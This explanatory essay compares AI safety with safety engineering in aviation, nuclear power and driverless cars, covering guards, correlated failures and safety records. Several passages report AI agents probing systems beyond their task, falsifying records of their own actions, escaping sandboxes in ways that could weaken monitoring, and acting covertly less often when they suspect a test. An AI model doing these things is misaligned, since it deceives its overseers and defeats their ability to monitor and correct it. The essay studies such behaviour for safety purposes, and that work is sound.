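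A model's hazards can change during training. OpenAI later found that rates of forbidden communication and of attempts to probe systems outside the task had risen during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. The next model may differ again, and developers' tests can miss the change. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found. OpenAI expects that it will be hard to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

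Much as a chemist might test a small sample first, OpenAI ran smaller training runs before its largest one. This helps only with hazards that appear at the smaller scale, and a model may not attempt an attack until it is capable enough to succeed.

An agent that escapes its sandbox may also weaken the monitoring, whereas leaking fuel doesn't alter a vapour detector's readings. A company therefore can't estimate the chance that both sandbox and monitoring fail by multiplying their separate failure rates. In July, agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all minor, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nobody can change them.

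A model that stops and reports the problem when its task is impossible would be the closest equivalent to an insensitive explosive. OpenAI is training models to do this, and Anthropic has added an impossible task to its tests. OpenAI also found that using the software and instructions from its ordinary ChatGPT product could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in ExploitGym. That figure comes from one benchmark, in an evaluation that OpenAI designed after the incident, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of obstacles.

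If OpenAI had kept those protections on in July, the attack would have been much less likely. But the company was testing what the models could do without them, partly to decide which safeguards a released model would need. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without any safeguards. Developers therefore have reason to keep testing unprotected models, and can make the tests safer mainly by isolating them from all other systems. Anthropic has moved some of its tests offline and discontinued others, which leaves it with less evidence of how its models behave on real websites.

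## Can a simple component keep a complex one safe?

A developer who isolates a model during tests relies on a barrier much simpler than the model. Engineers apply the same idea to systems in normal use by adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the complex one and can block it or take over. They must understand the guard and the limit it enforces, but can leave the complex component opaque.

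A hospital painkiller pump is an everyday example. After an operation, the patient presses a button when she wants more morphine. Lui Sha (2008) pointed out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that nobody can verify the patient's decisions, yet the pump has to be safe whatever she does. Suppose it gives 1 milligram per press and then ignores the button for six minutes (invented figures). She can get only about 10 milligrams an hour, however often she presses. The designers don't need to know how much pain she is in, but they do have to assume that she tolerates this dose and that the nurse has loaded a solution of the right strength.

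### Sorting with a program nobody has verified

Sha (2001) had already set out the general method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He likes to explain it with two programs that put a list in order. One, called bubble sort, is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. A safe combination works as follows:

1. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any.
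2. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once and confirms that every item is in order.
3. If the check fails, or the fast program takes longer than promised, bubble sort does the job.

Checking a million sorted items takes 999,999 comparisons. A good fast method needs about 20 million to sort them, so the check adds roughly 5% to the work. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could do the sorting. But the guarantee covers only correctness, not speed. If the fast program fails, bubble sort may need 500 billion comparisons, which would make the user wait about 25,000 times as long.

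The method works for sorting because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it. A flight controller's output is harder to check because nobody can say which of many possible rudder commands is correct. Sha therefore proposed checking whether a simple controller could still recover the aircraft after a command.

### The set of recoverable states

This design is called Simplex. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple verified controller stands by, and a monitor decides when to switch. Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. The monitor works with a smaller set,

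R = { x in S : if the simple controller takes over at x, the system stays in S from then on }.

A car two metres from a wall and moving at 70 kilometres an hour is in S, because it has not hit anything yet, but not in R. Before each command, the monitor computes every state the system could reach before the next check, allowing for measurement errors and outside disturbances. It accepts the command only if all those states are in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, so the simple controller can always take over. The proof requires no assumption about the high-performance controller.

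Crespo, Kenny and colleagues at NASA defined the same kind of set for aircraft. Their "safely recoverable flight envelope" is the set of states from which a control strategy can bring the aircraft safely back to level flight. Its boundary is much harder to calculate than a car's stopping distance, because the envelope can include states in which the wings have already stalled.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of a simple controller backing up a complex one. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha counted the older control laws as simple because engineers understood them well after long use, which is different from having few parts.

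Engineers must still verify that faults in a Simplex system's complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that the simple controller takes over in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers allowed for. A fault they did not think of can defeat these protections.

### When the car has to brake

A car approaching an obstacle shows how the boundary of R depends on physics. Let v be the car's speed, a the rate at which its brakes slow it down, and t the time the guard needs to react. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/2a before it stops. The guard can still prevent a collision as long as the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

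d > v²/2a + v × t.

At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a = 5 metres per second squared and t = half a second, a car travels 10 metres during the reaction time and another 40 while braking. The guard therefore has to act before the gap shrinks to 50 metres. Until then, it can let a learned driving system control the car without restriction.

The formula assumes that the car keeps a steady speed during the reaction time, but a faulty driving system might accelerate. If it speeds up at rate b, the guard needs

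d > v × t + ½bt² + (v + bt)²/2a.

With b = 3, this comes to 56.6 metres. If a designer left out the extra 6.6 metres, the proof would be correct, but only for a car that performs better than the real one.

Now suppose the road is wet, and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared. A guard that still assumes 5 lets the car get within 50 metres of the obstacle. After the 10 metres of reaction, the car has 40 metres left but needs 80 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 51 kilometres an hour, even though the guard worked as specified.

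A cautious designer could always assume a wet road. At 72 kilometres an hour, the guard would then have to act at least 90 metres before an obstacle. If the sensors have a range of only 50 metres, the car would have to slow to about 53 kilometres an hour, even on a dry road. The designer could allow higher speeds on dry roads by measuring how well the tyres grip, but the guard would then rely on another sensor that can fail.

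### The second protection system at Sizewell B

British nuclear engineers installed simple protection beside computers partly because they could not show that the computers were reliable enough. In June 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for reactor safety at the planned Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C power stations. The energy minister Michael Spicer replied that each would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers to protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the secondary system used "established United Kingdom technology". Another answer in Hansard shows that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the power company had made an acceptable safety case.

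The backup is provided only for the more frequent faults because the computer system is reliable enough to handle the rarer ones alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is one accident in 10 million years, and engineers can show that the computer system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years then leads to an accident at most once in 100 million years, well within the limit. A fault that occurs once a century could cause an accident as often as once in a million years, ten times too often. A backup that works nine times out of ten would be enough to meet the limit, if its failures were independent of the computer's.

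This arrangement differs slightly from Simplex because both systems monitor the reactor all the time and either can shut it down. An operator doesn't have to decide which one is right, but a false alarm in either system also stops the reactor.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation directly influenced the design of the UK EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed for Britain. Its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes significant concerns about how the reactor's control systems fitted together. The companies reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and added a Non-Computerised Safety System, which protects the reactor if all the computerised functions are lost, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They also made network messages travel only outwards from the main protection system, so that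 a fault in a less important computer could not reach it through the network.

Even with the backup, the regulator would not agree to construction until EDF and AREVA had shown that the new system really differed from the computerised ones. They also had to justify the reliability figures for the systems, separately and in combination. The later changes included different electronics for processing sensor signals, because two protection systems that rely on the same faulty measurement can fail together. In 2013 the regulator accepted the general design, subject to details for each site.

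Later designs have also kept protection that does not depend on software. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reviewed a small Rolls-Royce reactor and found that its hardwired backup had strong potential to be independent of the main protection system. The designers had put the backup in class 1, the highest safety class, and the main system in class 2.

### What happens when both systems fail together

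Suppose a main system and its backup each fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, we can multiply the two rates to find that both fail together on 1 demand in 100 million. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this kind of multiplication "simplistic".

The best-known evidence against assuming that different programs fail independently is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program. Most of the versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 inputs with more than one failure. The programmers were students, and the task was to decide whether to launch an interceptor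 at a missile, so the tenfold difference may not hold elsewhere. But the result suggests that assuming independence can underestimate how often a guard fails together with the system it protects.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose all failures occur within a share h of the demands, the difficult ones, and each system has an average failure rate of p. On a difficult demand, each fails with probability p/h, so the chance that both fail on any given demand is

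h × (p/h)² = p²/h.

Suppose two systems each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent on any given demand. If every demand is equally difficult, both systems fail together on 1 demand in 100 million. If failures occur only on the 1% of demands that are difficult, both fail together on 1 demand in a million. If only 0.1% of demands are difficult, both fail together on 1 in 100,000, so adding the second system reduces the failure rate only tenfold.

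Writing several versions of a program also divides the development effort among them. Sha modelled a program's failure rate as its complexity divided by the effort spent on it. Suppose a company that puts all its effort into one program gets a 90.5% chance of completing a mission without a failure. If it divides the same effort among three equally complex programs, each has only a 74.1% chance. Even if their failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three complete the mission without a failure is 83.3%, so the company would do better with one program.

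The result changes if the company spends half its effort on a fallback with a tenth of the complexity. The complex program's chance of success drops to 81.9%, but the fallback's is 98.0%. At least one of them works 99.6% of the time, assuming they fail independently and the switch between them never fails. The advantage comes from the fallback being much easier to get right.

Simplicity can also make it valid to multiply some probabilities. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed this for a complex system paired with a simpler one that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. If the complex system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the simple system contains a fault is fixed before any demand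 arrives, so it doesn't depend on which demands are difficult. Someone still has to justify the 1%, which hardly anyone could do for a large neural network.

### A guard made of neural networks

An aircraft collision avoidance system is also a guard, since it acts only when another aircraft comes too close. The designers of ACAS Xu, a version for drones, used a mathematical model of encounters to calculate the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds, directions and previous advice. The system can advise a gentle or sharp turn to either side, or report no conflict.

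The resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores and reduced the memory needed about a thousandfold. The networks performed about as well as the table in simulated encounters. But networks can give bad advice in situations that fall between the ones testers tried, so other researchers looked for a proof that they wouldn't.

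*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a method for this. They examined 45 small networks, each with 300 internal units. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative, and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If it were known which units output zero and which pass their input on, the network would reduce to linear equations. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex starts with the linear constraints and considers the two cases for a unit separately only when it has to.

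The researchers proved, for instance, that the networks they checked never output "no conflict" when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed. The proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, which no number of tests could do. For another property, they found an input on which a network gave advice they had hoped to rule out. A few checks ran out of time without an answer.

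These results do not cover inputs outside the specified ranges, or a sensor that reports the other aircraft in the wrong place. They also apply to only one piece of advice at a time. A drone follows a series of instructions while both aircraft move, and the series can end in a collision even if each instruction satisfies its own property. The proofs do not show that the table's advice was good. Small rounding errors can matter too, because they may make the network that runs on the aircraft differ slightly from the idealised one in the proof.

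In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed using both the table and the networks. The aircraft would use the compact networks where engineers had verified them, and keep only the parts of the table needed for the other cases. This saves less memory than replacing the whole table, but nobody has to prove the networks correct everywhere. As in Simplex, an older and better understood component covers the cases where engineers have not verified the new one.

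### Guards that have to see

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to AI in general. In their "dependability perspective", engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI, so they want designers to trust it as little as possible. They propose guarding the AI with several layers of simpler systems, including conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly.

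This works well for a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The guard needs only the drone's position, its speed and a map of the boundary, and it can use the braking formula from the car example. Emergency braking is harder because d is the distance to an obstacle, so although the formula is just as simple, the system also has to identify whether the shape ahead is a child, a plastic bag or a shadow.

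Bloomfield and Rushby concede that designers can hardly provide such perception without AI, so the guard itself may need a learned model. They recommend making that model different from the one that drives the car. This helps, but experience with separately written programs suggests some caution. Two networks can both miss a cyclist in low sun, even if different teams trained them.

An AI guard may still be easier to test than the system it guards, because its task is simpler. It has to detect solid objects in the car's path, while the driving system also has to interpret junctions, signals and other drivers' intentions. But the guard needs to avoid false alarms as well as missed obstacles. If it checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle in one check in a million, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. On a motorway, that could cause a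 collision.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urged developers to work on the "safe use of AI" instead of trying to build "safe AI", because they regard aligning opaque systems (training them to pursue the aims their developers intend) as intractable. Their short position paper gives little evidence that alignment is intractable. It also recommends AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". For systems that rarely fail, there are too few tests to demonstrate this, just as there are too few to demonstrate that the original system is reliable.

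Still, a developer can follow their advice without believing that alignment will fail. A developer who hopes a model will behave well can also limit the damage if it doesn't, as OpenAI does by combining training with isolation and monitoring.

### Speed limits, spending limits and "do no harm"

A spending limit is one of the easiest limits to enforce on an AI agent. If the agent has already spent s today and the limit is L, the payment system approves a new payment p only if

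s + p ≤ L.

With a daily limit of $500, the agent may waste $500, but the company can't lose more than that in a day. This holds only if the agent has no other way to pay and the guard counts payments still in progress. If the guard didn't count those payments, two agents that each requested $300 at the same moment could both get approval because the recorded total would still be zero.

The guard can enforce a spending limit without information about what the purchases are for. It can measure spending directly, its designers can set the limit in advance, and refusing a payment is usually safe. A speed limit has the same advantages, as long as slowing down is safe. Stopping a car in a tunnel may be unsafe, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, which is why the Boeing aircraft in Sha's example needed a second controller that could fly it.

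"Do no harm" has none of these advantages in open-ended work. Suppose the hospital's agent writes to a patient, "Take two tablets tonight". That may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another who takes a drug that interacts with the tablets. To tell the difference, a guard would need the patient's records, a knowledge of medicine and some way to judge whether the records were up to date, which would make it about as complex as the agent. Blocking the message is not a safe fallback either, because a patient who needs the tablets would go without them.

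In Simplex's terms, nobody can draw the boundary of S, so nobody can calculate R. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby do not think a guard can enforce general ethical rules. They add that a general-purpose agent may cause harm through its capabilities, without malfunctioning. For example, a guard that checks only for mistakes would let an agent give correct instructions to a user who asks for help with an attack.

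Designers can replace parts of the general rule with limits that a guard can check without judging whether an action is harmful. The hospital might allow the agent to draft messages but not send them, to contact only patients on today's list, and to open records but not delete them. Some companies already build this way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and identified containment as one of four ways organisations come to trust software that uses generative AI. The sample was too small and selective to show how common containment is, and the study did not measure whether it prevents failures.

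For triage, the hospital could use the six-question point score as a guard. Any patient above the score's threshold would go straight in, and the agent could move other patients forward but never hold these back. This would protect patients with clear danger signs even if the agent's judgement failed completely. It would also send in some patients who could safely have waited, and urgent patients might then queue behind them. If the nurse records a blood pressure wrongly, the score and the agent may both make the same mistake. The hospital would still depend on the agent for any patient whose illness shows in none of the six questions.

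## Can a good safety record replace understanding?

When no simple safeguard can check an opaque system's work, people can still measure how often the system is right. Some prominent researchers think this evidence is enough, and that also requiring an explanation can lead to deaths. Driverless taxis now have a long enough safety record to test that view.

### The black-box surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, asked on Twitter about a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. If the figures are right, a ban would leave 10 more of every 100 patients uncured.

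Yann LeCun, who shared the same prize and led AI research at Facebook at the time, had defended a similar position in NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). He argued that testing is what counts in the end, and pointed out that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to a talk at the same conference, he added that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

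The philosopher Alex London developed this into a full argument in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved, but doctors rarely have such knowledge. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his example of lithium, which doctors have prescribed for half a century to stabilise mood without being sure why it works.

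London also argued that explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About half of drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail, even though researchers had reasons to expect each one to work. London concluded that good trials are often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment. He would allow an opaque model only for the task on which it had proved accurate, and he wanted hospitals to compare it with normal care and keep checking it afterwards.

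Critics have questioned the comparison with medicines. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* objects that patients are also owed reasons for their treatment, and that nobody can follow or evaluate the reasons of a black box. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) finds X-ray machines a better comparison than pills, because only specialists may operate them and the user has to know how the machine can fail. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* replies that a preference for accurate black boxes may also harm patients if doctors misinterpret the output or refuse to use it. Whether this happens depends on how doctors behave, and the apartment experiments showed that a readable model can also make people's judgement worse.

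### Where the 90% comes from

Hinton's question takes the two cure rates as given, but Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, pointed out that the patients with the most difficult conditions may have gone to the human. Suppose each surgeon operates on 100 people (invented figures). The AI cures 84 of 90 easy cases and 6 of 10 hard ones, while the human cures 38 of 40 easy cases and 42 of 60 hard ones. The totals are 90% and 80%, as in Hinton's example, but the human does better with both easy cases (95% against 93%) and hard ones (70% against 60%). Randomly assigning patients to surgeons prevents this misleading comparison. Mayo supports randomized trials where they are feasible, and cites two groups of medical researchers who prefer them to explanations generated after the fact.

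The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective shows why the type of trial matters. London thought the model was right about who dies under the usual care, which is what it had learned to predict, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care. Caruana, on the other side of the 2017 debate, used the same case to argue that ordinary tests can miss a fault that someone reading the model would notice. A trial in which the model decided who went home could expose the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had been harmed.

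### What 271 million miles can show

Driving is a good test of the outcomes argument because there is a human record to compare with. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

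It takes far longer to show that the cars are slightly better. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the cars' true rate, the distance is roughly

λ₁ × ( 2.49 / (λ₀ − λ₁) )²,

where 2.49 is the value for 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. For cars with 20% fewer deaths, this comes to about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a small improvement takes enormously more driving to confirm than a large one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot drive their way to proof of safety before they put the cars on sale.

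Waymo has since driven nearly as far as the smaller of those distances. By its own count, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle (357 fewer).

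There must therefore have been about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance strongly affects a count that low. Its usual 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact.

The journal paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and divides the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The rate of these collisions was 96% lower than the human benchmark for those with a reported injury, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and 91% lower for those with an airbag deployment. Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

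Waymo presents all this as its own research. Outsiders can check the crash data, which come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, but the company supplies the mileage. The human benchmark also depends on judgement. Waymo uses rates for surface streets, which leaves out motorways. People fail to report many minor crashes to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and many old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car would be.

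In The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raises two further objections. The first is that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so there may be nobody on board to get hurt. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, that its airbags deploy without passengers, and that it also counts airbags in the other vehicles. The second is that Waymo has covered only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This objection is weak because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes and hardly at all on the share of all driving. The small share would matter if Waymo's miles were unlike the rest, as they are in some ways.

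Waymo's record does not yet support a separate claim about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 3 deaths in the 271 million miles it covers. Their standard requires 275 million miles without a death, so even with no deaths the record would fall just short. If fault is ignored, the record includes one death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, the standard requires about 435 million miles.

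The evidence for a strong claim may not be far off, though. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below that of human drivers, 580 million miles would give them a nearly 90% chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo had reached 221 million miles by the end of March and is adding about 50 million a quarter, so at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

### When a record stops being a guide

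A safety record predicts a system's future behavior only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Failures must also be visible and limited in size, and the system must behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Medicines come closest to meeting these conditions, and frontier language models are furthest from meeting them.

Doctors often prescribe a drug to patients who are older or sicker than those in its trials, but regulators at least approve it for listed uses. Waymo's five areas have mild winters, so we can learn little from its record about driving in snow. A language model has hardly any fixed conditions of use, because people give it new tasks every day and developers connect it to new tools. Good answers to a million medical questions are weak evidence about what an agent will do when it is allowed to order drugs.

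The compound in aspirin has not changed since 1950, but Waymo keeps updating its software, so its safety record comes partly from older versions. A large fleet can rebuild part of that record quickly. Waymo's March and June figures both imply about 3 serious crashes, so there seem to have been no new ones over 50 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 8. If the latest software were no better than a human driver, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 3,000. But human drivers would have had only about half a death over that distance, so a quarter without deaths is almost no evidence about the new version's risk of fatal crashes. Similarly, millions of users will soon expose a new language model's common mistakes, but a month without problems is almost no evidence about a kind of failure that its predecessor might have produced once in ten years.

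A safety record can miss some failures. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, about 20 times in Austin alone. No child was hit, so a count of injuries would have missed the problem. Doctors gave pregnant women the hormone DES for some thirty years before researchers noticed in 1971 that it could cause a rare cancer in the women's daughters. Someone using a language model may never discover that a summary left out an important clause. AI agents have also sometimes falsified the records of their own actions, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack.

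A car crash harms a limited number of people, but copies of the same software can all fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in many parts of the city at once. A crash rate calculated from thousands of separate trips does little to predict such a failure. AI agents can also act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, and how much harm many of them could do at once depends on what they can access.

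Unlike a chemical in a clinical trial, software can recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars that cut their emissions only when their software detected a test. Waymo largely avoids this problem because its record comes from ordinary rides. Developers of language models rely much more on staged tests, which the models often recognise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model scored an AUC of 0.83, somewhat below people's 0.92. OpenAI's measurements of November 2026 showed that in most attempts at one test, models spontaneously wrote that they suspected they were being tested.

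A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to stop acting covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking a rule. They reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests. But models in the tests often wrote that they were probably being evaluated, and when the researchers varied this belief, covert acts became rarer when the models held it and more common when they didn't. The researchers could not rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

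If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its safety record will understate how often it fails in real use. Suppose it breaks its rules in 1% of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 80% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, while users will experience 0.9%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 0.9%. Developers can count failures in real use instead, provided that somebody notices them and that the first ones do only tolerable harm.

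### Expanding in steps, and the first exposure

If each failure does limited harm, an operator can build up a record gradually. By the rule of three, after n trips without a failure, m further trips should bring at most about 3m/n failures on average. That limit is three failures if the operator doubles the number of trips, and 0.3 if it adds a tenth. The operator can choose a step whose worst likely harm is acceptable, and the larger record then justifies a larger step. Waymo's total grew by 23% between March and June 2026.

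If a single failure would be catastrophic, a safety record cannot justify the first use of a system, because there is no record yet to limit the estimated risk. Even later, the record helps little. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 a year, people would have to go about 3,000 years without one, bearing the risk the whole time.

A developer can start by collecting evidence on a smaller scale, giving an agent permissions too limited to do much damage. If the agent handles 100,000 refunds of up to $50 without a mistake, a company has good reason to raise the limit to $100. It has much less reason to let the agent control a power grid, because the task is different and the wider permission makes new kinds of harm possible.

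Hinton's later warnings are compatible with his question about the surgeon. A bad surgeon harms one patient at a time, and a hospital can stop the surgeon after a few. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he was talking about much larger risks. According to PC Gamer's *Godfather of deep learning quits Google and warns of AI dangers*, he said companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

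Physicists faced a first exposure of this kind in July 1945, before the first nuclear test. Edward Teller had earlier suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No safety record could settle the question, so his colleagues calculated that burning air would lose heat too fast to keep burning. They could do this because they had a well-tested theory of the reactions involved. Developers have no comparable theory of when a large network will attempt something harmful, so before a first exposure they have to rely mainly on limiting what the network can access.

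## Which lessons from other safety-critical fields hold for AI?

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and factory automation have turned long experience with dangerous systems into rules and standards. AI developers can't adopt all of these as they are, because a rule may depend on an assumption that AI systems don't meet. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, found such an assumption in the standards for machinery. Engineers give each safety function, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine, a Safety Integrity Level from 1 to 4, and look up the development methods for that level in a table. The standards don't explain why these methods make a function safe enough. They depend on the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple, so an engineer could follow every rule for a complicated one and still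 not know whether it was safe.

Learned models also have error rates far above the standards' failure targets. A level 4 function may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, or 1 in 100,000 at the strict end of the range. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. Even the best of these models would fail 10 times as often as the looser limit allows. Some models have improved since 2022. The standards also apply these targets only to random hardware faults, so missing them doesn't mean that a model formally breaks the rules. But the gap does suggest that new tables of methods for AI would not be enough.

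### Six lessons and what they assume

The table sets out six common lessons from safety engineering, the assumption behind each, and how well AI systems meet it.

| Lesson | What it assumes | Do AI systems meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parts mean fewer unforeseen interactions | Engineers can list the parts and see how they affect one another | Yes for the software and tools around a model. No for the model itself, which counts as one part but has billions of interacting weights |
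| Every function traces to a written requirement | Someone can write down what the system should do | Yes for permissions and spending limits. No for tasks such as judging how ill a patient looks |
| Components can be tested alone | A component behaves the same way in the whole system as in the test | Partly for a narrow model with fixed inputs. Hardly for an agent, which may act differently with other tools or when it suspects a test |
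| Proven designs are reused | The design stays the same, and so do its conditions of use | Yes for an unchanged model doing the same task. No after retraining or in a new task |
| Changes are small and reviewed | A small change has small effects, and reviewers can read it | Mostly for ordinary code. No for retraining |
| Accidents are reported and studied | Investigators can get the evidence and publish what they find | The records are unusually good, but companies control most of the access |

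AI systems most clearly fall short of the lessons from other safety-critical fields that require people to inspect the model itself. They do better on lessons about the surrounding software or the organisation. For example, a developer can limit the number of tools a system has and restrict its permissions, even though nobody can simplify or restrict the model's weights in the same way.

### Controlling a system without reading it

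Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed an approach that depends less on inspecting each part. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, even if no part fails. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the jolt of the legs unfolding made their sensors signal a landing, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers would expect, and the software followed its written requirements, which didn't mention such false signals.

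Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. The hospital's triage agent, for instance, can page a doctor. There are four ways this could go wrong:

- The agent doesn't page anyone for a patient in shock.
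- It pages a doctor for a patient with a sprained ankle, and the doctor leaves someone who needs her.
- It pages the doctor too late, after waiting for a blood test.
- It stops repeating the page before anyone has answered.

The analysts then look for causes, such as an out-of-date patient record or a pager with a flat battery. To guard against the flat battery, they might require the paging software to repeat the message until a person confirms it, whatever the agent does. They can add this rule without knowing anything about the agent's weights. But they can't use the analysis to work out how often the agent will fail to send the page.

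*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on Leveson's work to offer seven lessons for preventing harm from AI. Dobbe argues that developers cannot make a system safe by working on the model alone, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied Leveson's STPA method to an existing sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. This was a paper exercise, so it doesn't show that STPA would have prevented a real accident.

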